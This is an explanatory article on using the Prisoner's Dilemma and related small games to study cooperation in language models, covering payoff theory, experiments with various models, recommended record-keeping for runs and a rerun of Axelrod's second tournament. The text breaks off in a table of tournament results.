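# Simple Games as Testbeds for Cooperation in AI: What to Record and What the Results Show

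## The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which any number of players can face this same conflict. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. AI researchers now have language models play the game and record whether they cooperate.

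### One round

A player is anyone or anything that chooses moves, such as a person, a short program or a language model. A move is a choice among the options the rules allow, and a payoff is the number a player receives once everyone has moved. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. For games with many rounds, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* defines a strategy as a rule that specifies a move for every possible history.

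In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (5). Both players get the reward, R, when both cooperate (3), and the punishment, P, when both defect (1). The sucker's payoff, S, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in his computer tournaments around 1980, and they remain common.

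Other payoffs would also work if they met two conditions, which Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) state in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The first creates the dilemma. The second matters only over several rounds, where it stops the players from doing better by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Each player would then get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. If T were 7, the first condition would still hold, but taking turns would bring an average of 3.5 a round, and two players who each cooperated half the time could be cooperating as well as the game permits.

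In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from his own payoffs, without guessing at the other player's character or intelligence. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player could gain by changing his own move alone.

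### Many rounds

In a repeated game, players play the same game for several rounds and can react to earlier rounds. Defecting is still the dominant choice within each round, but it may lower a player's payoff in later rounds, depending on the other player's strategy. A few strategies recur in the literature.

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | Cooperates whatever happens |
| Always defect (ALLD) | Defects whatever happens |
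| Random | Cooperates with probability one half |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats its move after T or R, changes it after P or S |
| Generous tit for tat | Plays tit for tat but overlooks a fixed share of defections |

Tit for tat is the famous one because it won both of Axelrod's tournaments, though Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, trace that success partly to the tournament's design and payoff values. It also has a known weakness. If moves sometimes go wrong by accident, one slip between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long match their average sinks to that of two random players, (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25 a round in place of 3. The generous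 version exists to break such runs. The share of defections it should forgive follows from a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which comes to one third for the payoffs used here. (The entry itself prints 25 per cent, which does not agree with its own formula.)

GRIM is the easiest strategy to calculate with, and John Nash had already described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Write δ for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose the other player uses GRIM and nobody has defected yet. A player who keeps cooperating gets R now, R again with probability δ, R once more with probability δ², and so on:

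R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets T, once. From the next round on GRIM defects for ever, and since the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, every later round brings P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the threshold:

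δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, a match lasts two rounds on average, and cooperating and defecting both have an expected total of 6. At δ = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. At δ = 0.25, they are 4 and about 5.3, so GRIM's threat no longer deters defection. Waiting to defect does not help, because δ is constant and the comparison is the same in every round with no earlier defection.

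The threshold of 0.5 applies to GRIM, which uses the harshest punishment available, permanent retaliation. Tit for tat forgives, so a player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation to earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This sequence is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when δ is at least 2/3. A match with δ = 0.6 is therefore long enough for GRIM to sustain cooperation but too short for tit for tat to do so.

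Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but it does not make cooperation the predicted result. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A body of results called the folk theorem shows that a long enough game has equilibria with any given rate of mutual cooperation from zero to one. So theory alone is not enough to conclude that an AI agent made a mistake by defecting throughout a long match. That depends on whom it was playing and what it had reason to expect.

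### A known last round

The calculation above assumed that no round is known to be the last. Suppose instead that both players know the match has exactly ten rounds. No round follows the tenth, so it is an ordinary one-round dilemma, and both defect. In round nine, both know that nothing they do will change round ten, so cooperating earns no later return and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, then seven, and so on back to the first. Under this reasoning, called backward induction, each player earns 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have brought. GRIM's threat to punish defection no longer deters it, because the other player will defect in later rounds anyway.

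The logic is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, believe the other is rational, believe that the other believes the same, and keep these beliefs even after seeing the other do something the theory rules out. Some critics argue that a player who has seen eight rounds of mutual cooperation need not expect defection in the ninth. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the paradox for ideally rational players but describes its implications for ordinary, imperfect ones as limited. Relaxing the assumptions slightly also changes the result. In a model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, a small suspicion that the other player might be using tit for tat is enough to support cooperation until close to the end. People behave much like this, playing long matches of known length about as they play matches of unknown length, except in the final few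 rounds.

An experimenter who does not want the end of the match to influence the moves can give every round the same chance of being followed by another, with no maximum that the players could work out. Backward induction then has no last round to start from. Hiding the horizon, the number of rounds to be played, is not enough if both players know that the match cannot go beyond a hundred rounds, because backward induction can still start at round one hundred.

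Experiments with language models differ in whether the model knows how many rounds it will play. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) ran every match for thirty rounds, but the prompt indicated only that there was a good chance of another round. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the current round, the total and the number of rounds remaining. The textbook justification for defecting in the last round therefore applies under the second prompt, but a defection in round thirty of Das and Dube's matches must have another explanation.

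### The donation game, the public goods game and the stag hunt

Other small games change one feature of the Prisoner's Dilemma and so bring a different problem to the front.

In the donation game, a player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. If both donate, each gets b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one donates, the donor gets −c and the other gets b. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which refusing saves exactly c whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Players decide only whether to bear a cost for someone else's gain, so the game suits work on indirect reciprocity, where players treat others according to how those others treated third parties. The GRIM threshold simplifies to c/b, so if help costs 1 and is worth 3, a continuation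 probability of one third is enough. The same ratio appears in biology without retaliation. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, unconditional cooperators can compete with defectors only if the share of their encounters reserved for their own kind exceeds c/b.

In the public goods game, each of n players may put a sum c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, every contribution gives each player mc/n. With four players, a contribution of 10 and a factor of 2, a lone contributor gets back 5 and so loses 5, but if all four contribute, each gets back 20. There is a dilemma whenever m lies between 1 and n. The game isolates the problem of free-riding, which is harder to deal with than defection between two players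 because a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider takes the same amount away from everyone else who contributed.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. With the usual payoffs, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. R is now the highest payoff, so neither hunter is tempted to desert a partner who turns up. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is each hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will come with probability q expects 4q from the stag and 3 from a hare, and so should hunt stag only if q is at least three quarters. Both hunters want the same outcome but may fail to reach it because they lack assurance that the other will come.

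The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose two players must each commit to either GRIM or permanent defection at δ = 0.9. Two GRIM players expect 30 each and two defectors 10 each. When the strategies meet, the defector expects 14 and the GRIM player 9. Since 30 is now the highest of the four payoffs, repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt. It is one that favours cooperation, because GRIM is the better choice if the chance that the other player has also chosen it exceeds one in seventeen. Players who fail to cooperate in a long match may therefore expect their partner to defect, rather than wish to exploit them.

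### How a language model plays

A language-model agent plays such a game entirely through text. In each round, a program writes a prompt containing the payoffs and the earlier moves, the model returns a response, and a parser turns that response into a move. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, the response has one field for reasoning and another for the choice, "Cooperate" or "Defect". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) required the model to return exactly one character, B or Y, for "Blue" or "Yellow". If the parser finds no move, the program needs a rule for what to enter.

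The prompt also serves as the agent's memory. Das and Dube included only the ten most recent rounds, so a defection in round three was no longer in the prompt by round fourteen. GRIM depends on whether the other player has ever defected, so a model with such a prompt can follow it only as far as those ten rounds allow.

### Three meanings of "cooperation"

Writers on these games use "cooperation" for a move, for an outcome and for a disposition, often within one paragraph.

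Cooperation, as a move, is the option that the experimenter has labelled C. The agent need not know the label. A model may answer "B" to choose a colour, and the researcher records that answer as "cooperated". Reported cooperation rates count such moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent for 25 models on an identical prompt. These figures are the shares of choices that went to one option, which the models saw under a randomised abstract name.

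Cooperation as an outcome means a result that is better for every player than mutual defection. One agent can't produce it alone. An agent that makes the cooperative move in every round against ALLD scores 0 and never reaches a cooperative outcome. Players can also reach a cooperative outcome while often defecting. Two players who take turns exploiting each other defect in half of their moves, yet each averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

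A disposition is a lasting tendency of the agent itself, which would show up with other partners, payoffs and stakes. Nobody observes it directly, and one match in Das and Dube shows why it is hard to infer from play. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B cooperated for seven rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, then defected in the remaining twenty-three. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model scored 136 points and its partner 21, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 90. A recording stopped after round seven would have shown only cooperation, as it would have for ALLC, tit for tat or GRIM.

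The choice of opponent can hide such differences completely. Tit for tat never defects first, so every strategy that also never defects first will cooperate with it in every round, regardless of how that strategy would respond to a defection. Runs of defections are ambiguous too. Das and Dube found that as mutual defections accumulated in the record, their model increasingly mistook a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects. By then the opponent's recent moves fitted both strategies, and a single cooperative move from the model would have distinguished them.

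## Why small formal games are used to study cooperation

Play in the game has been hard to interpret since Flood and Dresher first ran it at the Rand Corporation in January 1950. The two players competed for pennies and communicated only their moves. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which favoured the column player. The table shows them in cents, with Row's first.

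| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Row earned 40 cents and Column earned 65. If both had always defected, as the only equilibrium requires, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times. These totals and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, only Row defected in 18, and only Column defected in 8.

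Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people tend not to play equilibrium strategies, and that a principle of splitting the difference explains such games better. Nash disagreed because he regarded a hundred rounds between the same two people as one long game, in which he expected something close to conditional cooperation, with a little aggression at the end. To test the equilibrium of the single round, he would have rotated the players and told them nothing about the others' choices until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and kept their interpretation. Much of the appeal of small games is that they make disagreements this specific. Both sides were arguing about the same exact prediction and the same list of moves, and Nash could turn his objection into a design for another experiment.

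### Isolating the conflict

A person who turns down a joint venture may be greedy, but he may also distrust the partner, misunderstand the terms or have a better offer. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with its two moves and four outcomes, removes most of these possibilities. Early experimenters simplified on purpose. Roth describes a 1954 experiment in which Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering allowed players only a few kinds of bid because nobody yet had a theory that could deal with free negotiation.

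One objection is that people usually cooperate through negotiation, promises and the choice of a partner, so a game without these leaves out much of the subject. Players also bring in motives that the payoffs do not describe. In the unequal game of 1950, Row defected regularly because he was unhappy to be earning less than Column, and Column retaliated. Kalisch and his colleagues later recommended unequal games so that players would see no obviously fair way to settle, although the inequality in the 1950 game had given Row a grievance.

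A small game makes such motives easier to find, though it doesn't keep them out. An experimenter who suspects resentment can equalise the payoffs, keep everything else the same and see whether Row's defections stop. Changing only one thing is much harder in the richer environments covered under "Whether results carry over outside the game".

### A benchmark from theory

A cooperation rate of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher can compare it with how a player who cared only about their own payoff would act in the same kind of match.

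People often depart from the theoretical prediction that players will defect from the start. *The possibility of co-operation*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes an experiment by Selten and Stoecker (1986) in which subjects played twenty-five ten-round matches in a row. Typically, a pair cooperated for some rounds, then one player defected, and neither cooperated again.

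A benchmark that predicts behaviour poorly can still be useful, because it helps researchers interpret departures from it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the models knew that the match had ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and in none of the last. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3 per cent throughout. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent usual among people. The prospect of later points does not explain Claude's cooperation in the last round, because no round follows it. The author suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that the model may simply not apply backward induction.

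The benchmark also assumes that the player wants the payoffs. In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman dismissed answers to hypothetical choices as worthless because a person cannot know how he would react to a real one. Experimental economists now usually pay subjects according to their results. A language model receives no money, only points in a prompt, and while some prompts tell it to collect as many as possible, others only list the payoffs. The benchmark therefore describes what a player would do if it wanted points. A model that earns less than it could may have reasoned badly or may have been pursuing another aim, such as treating its partner fairly.

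### Control over the opponent

When two people play each other, each one's moves depend on the other's, so it is hard to tell who caused what. Early on, experimenters therefore began replacing one player with a program. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents each play three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move with a set probability. They wanted to know whether small changes in that probability would alter how the subjects played.

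In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues used the same technique on five models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of its predecessors, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each match lasted ten rounds, as stated in the prompt, with payoffs of 10 for T, 8 for R, 5 for P and 0 for S. The moves had the neutral names J and F. The models played each other and three fixed strategies: ALLC, ALLD and one that defected only in the first round.

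Against the one-time defector, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected nine times, scoring 90 points to its opponent's 10. Had it cooperated throughout, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82, so defecting raised its own score but reduced the joint score from 154 to 100. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in these games, but their scores support only "unforgiving". Against ALLC, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80, although it could have scored 100 by always defecting. It also cooperated throughout with a copy of itself. A selfish player would have exploited ALLC, as Claude 2 did for 98 points. GPT-4's play looks more like GRIM, and the fixed opponents show this because ALLC and the one-time defector differ in only one move.

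The experimenters also controlled the information GPT-4 received. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating after a defection. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, also tested older models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. They varied the opponent's hostility by having it cooperate at random with a fixed probability, set anywhere from 0 to 1. Each model played a hundred matches of a hundred rounds at each setting, with a prompt to aim for the highest total in the long run. Beforehand, the researchers asked the models about the rules, past moves and current totals, and the models answered most kinds of question correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

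| Model | Cooperation as the opponent became friendlier |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Close to zero until the opponent cooperated in 40 per cent of rounds, then a steep rise, centred between 60 and 70 per cent |
| Llama 3 | Below 30 per cent against every opponent that ever defected, but almost 100 per cent against one that never did |
| GPT-3.5 | Between 20 and 40 per cent against hostile opponents, and short of full cooperation even against ALLC |

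These opponents do not react to the other player's moves, so defecting earns more than cooperating at every setting, even the friendliest. Llama 3, which Fontana and colleagues describe as exploitative, therefore came closest to following its instructions, though it gave up points when it cooperated with ALLC. But the models did not know that their opponents were random, and a player who hopes to be rewarded later has a reason to cooperate. The experiment shows how the models responded to a given level of hostility, but not whether they could build cooperation with a partner who responds to them.

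Because experimenters control the game, their choices can produce the result. By 1960 researchers were already reporting contradictory levels of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) attributed the contradictions to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. Fontana and colleagues found a more recent example with Llama 2. When the model played against ALLD, a strategy that always defects, and could see the whole history, it began to defect after five to ten rounds, then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round fifty. When it saw only the latest ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers chose the ten-round memory for the main experiment because it gave the result they considered logical against ALLD, so their figures for Llama 2 reflect that choice as well as the model.

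Researchers can address this by varying these choices too. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels and the unit of payment, and GPT-4 still hardly ever resumed cooperating with the player that had defected once. The rate of joint cooperation was 0.1 or less in all but two versions, both of which paid in coins. This is good evidence that the wording did not cause GPT-4's failure to resume cooperation, though the two exceptions show that even the name of a currency can affect the result.

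### Thousands of matches

Flood and Dresher reported one pair of players in detail. Fontana and colleagues collected 10,000 moves from each model at each level of hostility, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* draws on 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. Such games are cheap to run. A 2026 audit, described in "Recording moves", ran 1,855 games for about 80 dollars.

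A thousand matches by one model under one prompt resemble a thousand observations of one person more than a survey of a thousand people. Akata and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their replies are, to zero, so repeating a match against a fixed strategy would have told them little. Fontana and colleagues set it to 0.7 and averaged over a hundred matches. Their confidence intervals cover chance variation between matches, but not how the results would differ with another prompt, other payoffs or another model.

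Playing many matches does not make up for poor reporting either. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. They used Axelrod's payoffs and two kinds of match. One lasted exactly fifty rounds, and the other had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of twenty rounds. With twenty repetitions of each pairing, a single model would play 4,800 matches of each kind. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, seldom defected first, retaliated when provoked and were generous.

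The paper does not name the models, so readers cannot tell which systems it is praising. It also compares the best model with ten people when the opponent's strategy changes mid-match. According to the introduction, the model adapted more slowly than the people, but in the table the model took 3.7 rounds to recover and the people took 5.4. According to the conclusion, the people cooperated more after the change, but the table lists cooperation rates of 62.3 per cent for the people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

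The payoffs also look wrong. Singh and colleagues report that the model cooperated in 81.4 per cent of rounds against fixed strategies and had an average payoff of 4.25. A player can earn at most 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the average at that cooperation rate can be no higher than 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5, or about 3.37. At least one of the two reported figures must be mistaken, unless they cover different rounds. The result against the 240 strategies deserves little weight until someone publishes the matches. However, a reader can find this problem with simple arithmetic, which would hardly be possible if the models had been negotiating contracts.

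Matches in small games take few resources to run, which is most useful when researchers vary the matches and repeat old experiments with new models. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8.3 per cent of its moves and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8 per cent. Among OpenAI's, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but this drop may reflect size as well as age, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of its moves. The benchmark CoopEval also found that recent models mostly defect in one-shot games (see "Recording reputation"). Results for Llama 2 or GPT-4 are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the same experiments are easy to run again.

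### The same game for people and machines

A player in a small formal game only has to supply a move, so a person, a tit-for-tat program, a program that learns from its payoffs and a language model can all fill the same role. Researchers can compare them directly, let them play each other, and draw on a long record of human play. Guyer and Rapoport (1972), in *2 × 2 games played once*, mention a bibliography of experimental gaming with some 1,000 entries, only about twenty years after the first studies.

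Comparisons between people and models can show large differences in cooperation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people whose partners changed between rounds cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several open models, whose weights anyone can download, cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. But the models' partner in that condition was an agent without memory, whereas human partners can remember earlier rounds.

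Other comparisons with people are looser. Fontana and colleagues call two of their models more cooperative than people based on earlier human experiments, but they had no people play the same random opponents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares its models' cooperation rates with a human average of 37 per cent. That average comes from one-shot games, while the models played ten rounds, and repetition gives even a selfish player reasons to cooperate.

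Two players given the same rules are not necessarily playing the same game. Akata and colleagues tried several smaller models and dropped them because they picked whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time. A researcher could have recorded such a model as cooperative or uncooperative, depending on the order of the options.

The best way to address these doubts is to have people and models play each other. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4 without knowing whether their opponent was human. Both players had the same rules and history, but only the people were paid, at a penny per point. Some played against ordinary GPT-4, and others against a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. The prediction step slightly increased joint cooperation but made no detectable difference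 to the people's scores.

### Is the Prisoner's Dilemma overused?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is only one kind of cooperation problem. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that in many situations people mainly need to coordinate. In one of his experiments, which Roth reports, two people who cannot communicate each write down how much of 100 dollars they claim. If the claims total 100 dollars or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Claiming more helps a player only if the other claims less, so each has to guess which division the other will find obvious.

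Researchers need more than the Prisoner's Dilemma because success in one kind of problem does not imply success in another. Akata and colleagues tested this by having models play 144 two-by-two games, in which two players each choose between two moves. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had played to maximize its points. GPT-4 scored 0.992 in win–win games, where the best choice is obvious, 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, and 0.798 in games where both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.

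These averages are weak evidence of cooperation because they count only the model's own points and the games differ in how much two players can earn together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, for example, two models that always cooperate score 0.8 each, and a model can score higher only by exploiting its partner.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both go to football, the first gets 10 points and the second 7. If both go to the ballet, these scores are reversed, and if they go separately, neither gets any points. People who play repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two chose the same option in only five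 of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had taken turns, each would have earned 85.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's moves, it did so correctly from round five onwards, but it did not act on its predictions. Once they made it predict before choosing, it began to alternate. With the same change, human players coordinated with GPT-4 more often and earned more in the Battle of the Sexes, but their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not change.

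GPT-4 gained points in the Prisoner's Dilemma by not forgiving the other player, but it lost 35 points in a different game by not taking turns, so greed doesn't explain this failure. A researcher who had used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would have missed the problem and might have tried to make the model more generous, when it lacked a way to act on its own predictions.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across 25 newer models, a much narrower range than that of their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two models that coordinate about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how often they cooperate. A model's cooperation rate also did not predict how large a share it would demand in bargaining.

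The objection therefore holds against using the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only test of cooperation, but not against small games in general, since other small games exposed the gap and took no more resources to run. A researcher who wants to know how well a model cooperates should include at least one game in which the players are tempted to exploit each other and one in which they only have to agree on what to do.

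## Recording the setup of a run

Repeating an old experiment with a new model is easy only if someone recorded the original setup. The experimenter chooses the payoffs, the opponents, the model and the wording before the first move, and a list of moves doesn't show most of these choices. The table lists what to save and what nobody can check later if it is missing.

| Item | What to save | What nobody can check without it |
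|---|---|---|
| Game and payoffs | The payoff table in the code | Whether the reported scores are possible |
| Horizon | The rule that ends a match, the actual lengths, and what players hear about them | Whether a late defection was a response to the approaching end |
| Matching | Who plays whom, how often, and whether partners change | Whether a score reflects the player or its partners |
| Opponents | Their code | What the player was responding to |
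| Prompts | Every message in full, as sent | Whether the wording invited the result |
| Model version | The dated identifier and the provider | Which model played |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and any similar setting | How much of the variation between runs the settings caused |
| Response-length limit | The maximum length of a reply | Whether the limit cut a reply short |
| Memory window | How many past rounds the prompt contains, and in what format | Whether the model could have known of an earlier defection |
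| Random seeds | One for each source of chance | Whether an outcome was luck |
| Code version | The exact version of the program and of the packages it uses | Whether the procedure in the paper is the one that ran |

Each entry should come from the program, because a paper describes what its authors meant to run, which may differ from what they ran. For instance, the payoff table in Singh and colleagues' code would help explain their average score, which looks impossible.

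The horizon affects which comparisons are valid. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated steadily in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the paper gives no equilibrium benchmark because the players did not know the horizon. The audit also limited response length, which left some replies empty. "Recording moves" describes the consequences.

The record of a run should include the prompt itself, because a summary of the game can fit several different prompts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the payoffs and the ten rounds fixed and varies the format of the agent's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the memory. A description of only the payoffs and the number of rounds would fit all of these versions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*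 (2026) applies a similar design to newer models. When two models play each other, its program randomizes which one it prompts first in each round, in case a fixed order affects play. The record should include that detail too.

A model's everyday name is not precise enough to identify what played, because it can refer to several versions. OpenAI, for example, has offered at least three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024.

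A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A run may need several seeds, such as one for an opponent that plays at random, one for the length of the match and one for the order of the options.

With a complete record, another researcher can rerun the code, executing the same program with the same inputs and expecting the same moves. To reproduce a result, the researcher rebuilds the experiment as closely as the surviving materials allow and checks whether the same finding appears, even if the numbers differ. To replicate it with new agents, the researcher puts different players into the same game, which tests whether the finding holds for other players. A failed rerun points to the software or to missing inputs, but a failed replication may only mean that the new agents behave differently.

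### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod's two tournaments are the best-known experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody can rerun them. He invited academics and the wider public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines, to submit programs to play the game. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program called Random, and Axelrod ranked the programs by average payoff.

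Axelrod's first tournament drew 14 entries, and tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. The second had 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again, even though the entrants could study the earlier results. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy never defects first, retaliates when the other player defects, forgives afterwards, does not try to outscore its partner, and is simple.

Only the published report survives from the first tournament. For the second, the University of Michigan still hosts the Fortran code for the entrants' strategies, but the final program that ran the tournament and its random seed are lost. Knight and colleagues made the surviving strategies run on modern computers and called the original functions without rewriting them, so that their own interpretation of a strategy could not change how it played.

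They also had to work out how long the matches were. Axelrod had announced a 0.00346 chance that a match would end after any given move, which makes the median length 200 moves. In practice he drew five lengths at random before play began and used the same five for every pair. His report gives their average as 151 but lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308. Five matches averaging 151 moves add up to 755, so the missing match had 156 moves, or anywhere from 154 to 158 if Axelrod rounded the average.

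### 25,000 reruns

Because the seed was missing, Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, which had come third in the original tournament, won 31 per cent. (The paper's discussion gives Borufsen 35 per cent, but its table gives 31.) Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but can break out of repeated retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, and if so, it switches to defection. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.861.

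Tit for tat was the most likely winner of the second tournament, but another entry would have won with more than a third of the random seeds. Axelrod could not have reported this, because he ran the tournament only once, with five matches for each pair. Small details of the setup are also worth recording when the lead is only 0.017 points. For example, a strategy that always defects earns 1 point a round against a copy of itself, while a strategy that never defects first earns 3. Including these matches raises the second strategy's average relative to the first's by about 2/63, or 0.03 points. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament with and without them, and tit for tat came first both times.

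Forty of the 63 strategies changed rank, most of them by no more than three places. The largest change near the top was in Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten moves and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and the opponent's cooperation rate so far is below both 60 per cent and a number drawn at random between 0 and 1.

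To apply this rule, the program counts the opponent's cooperative moves, but the original code doesn't reset the count to zero when a match begins. In later matches, the count could therefore include an earlier opponent's moves, making the current opponent look more cooperative than it was. The program would then fail to punish defections when it should.

Knight and colleagues corrected the error before running the tournament. The corrected program outscored the entries now ranked second or third in only one of the 25,000 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain its original second place. The error may not explain it either, because if Axelrod's program ran every match separately, the count would have started at zero each time. Knight and colleagues also consider two other possible explanations, an unrecorded change to Champion's code and a difference between old and new Fortran compilers. Deciding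 between these explanations would require the lost tournament program.

### Other opponents and occasional mistakes

The second tournament favoured tit for tat. The strategies cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, and many entrants, knowing that tit for tat had won the first tournament, had written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Knight and colleagues tested how much the mix of entrants mattered by adding up to four strategies from a pool of 209 that had not taken part. They worked through every possible combination, nearly 79 million tournaments.

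| Strategies added | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's entry wins |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 15% |
| Two | 72% | 27% |
| Three | 61% | 37% |
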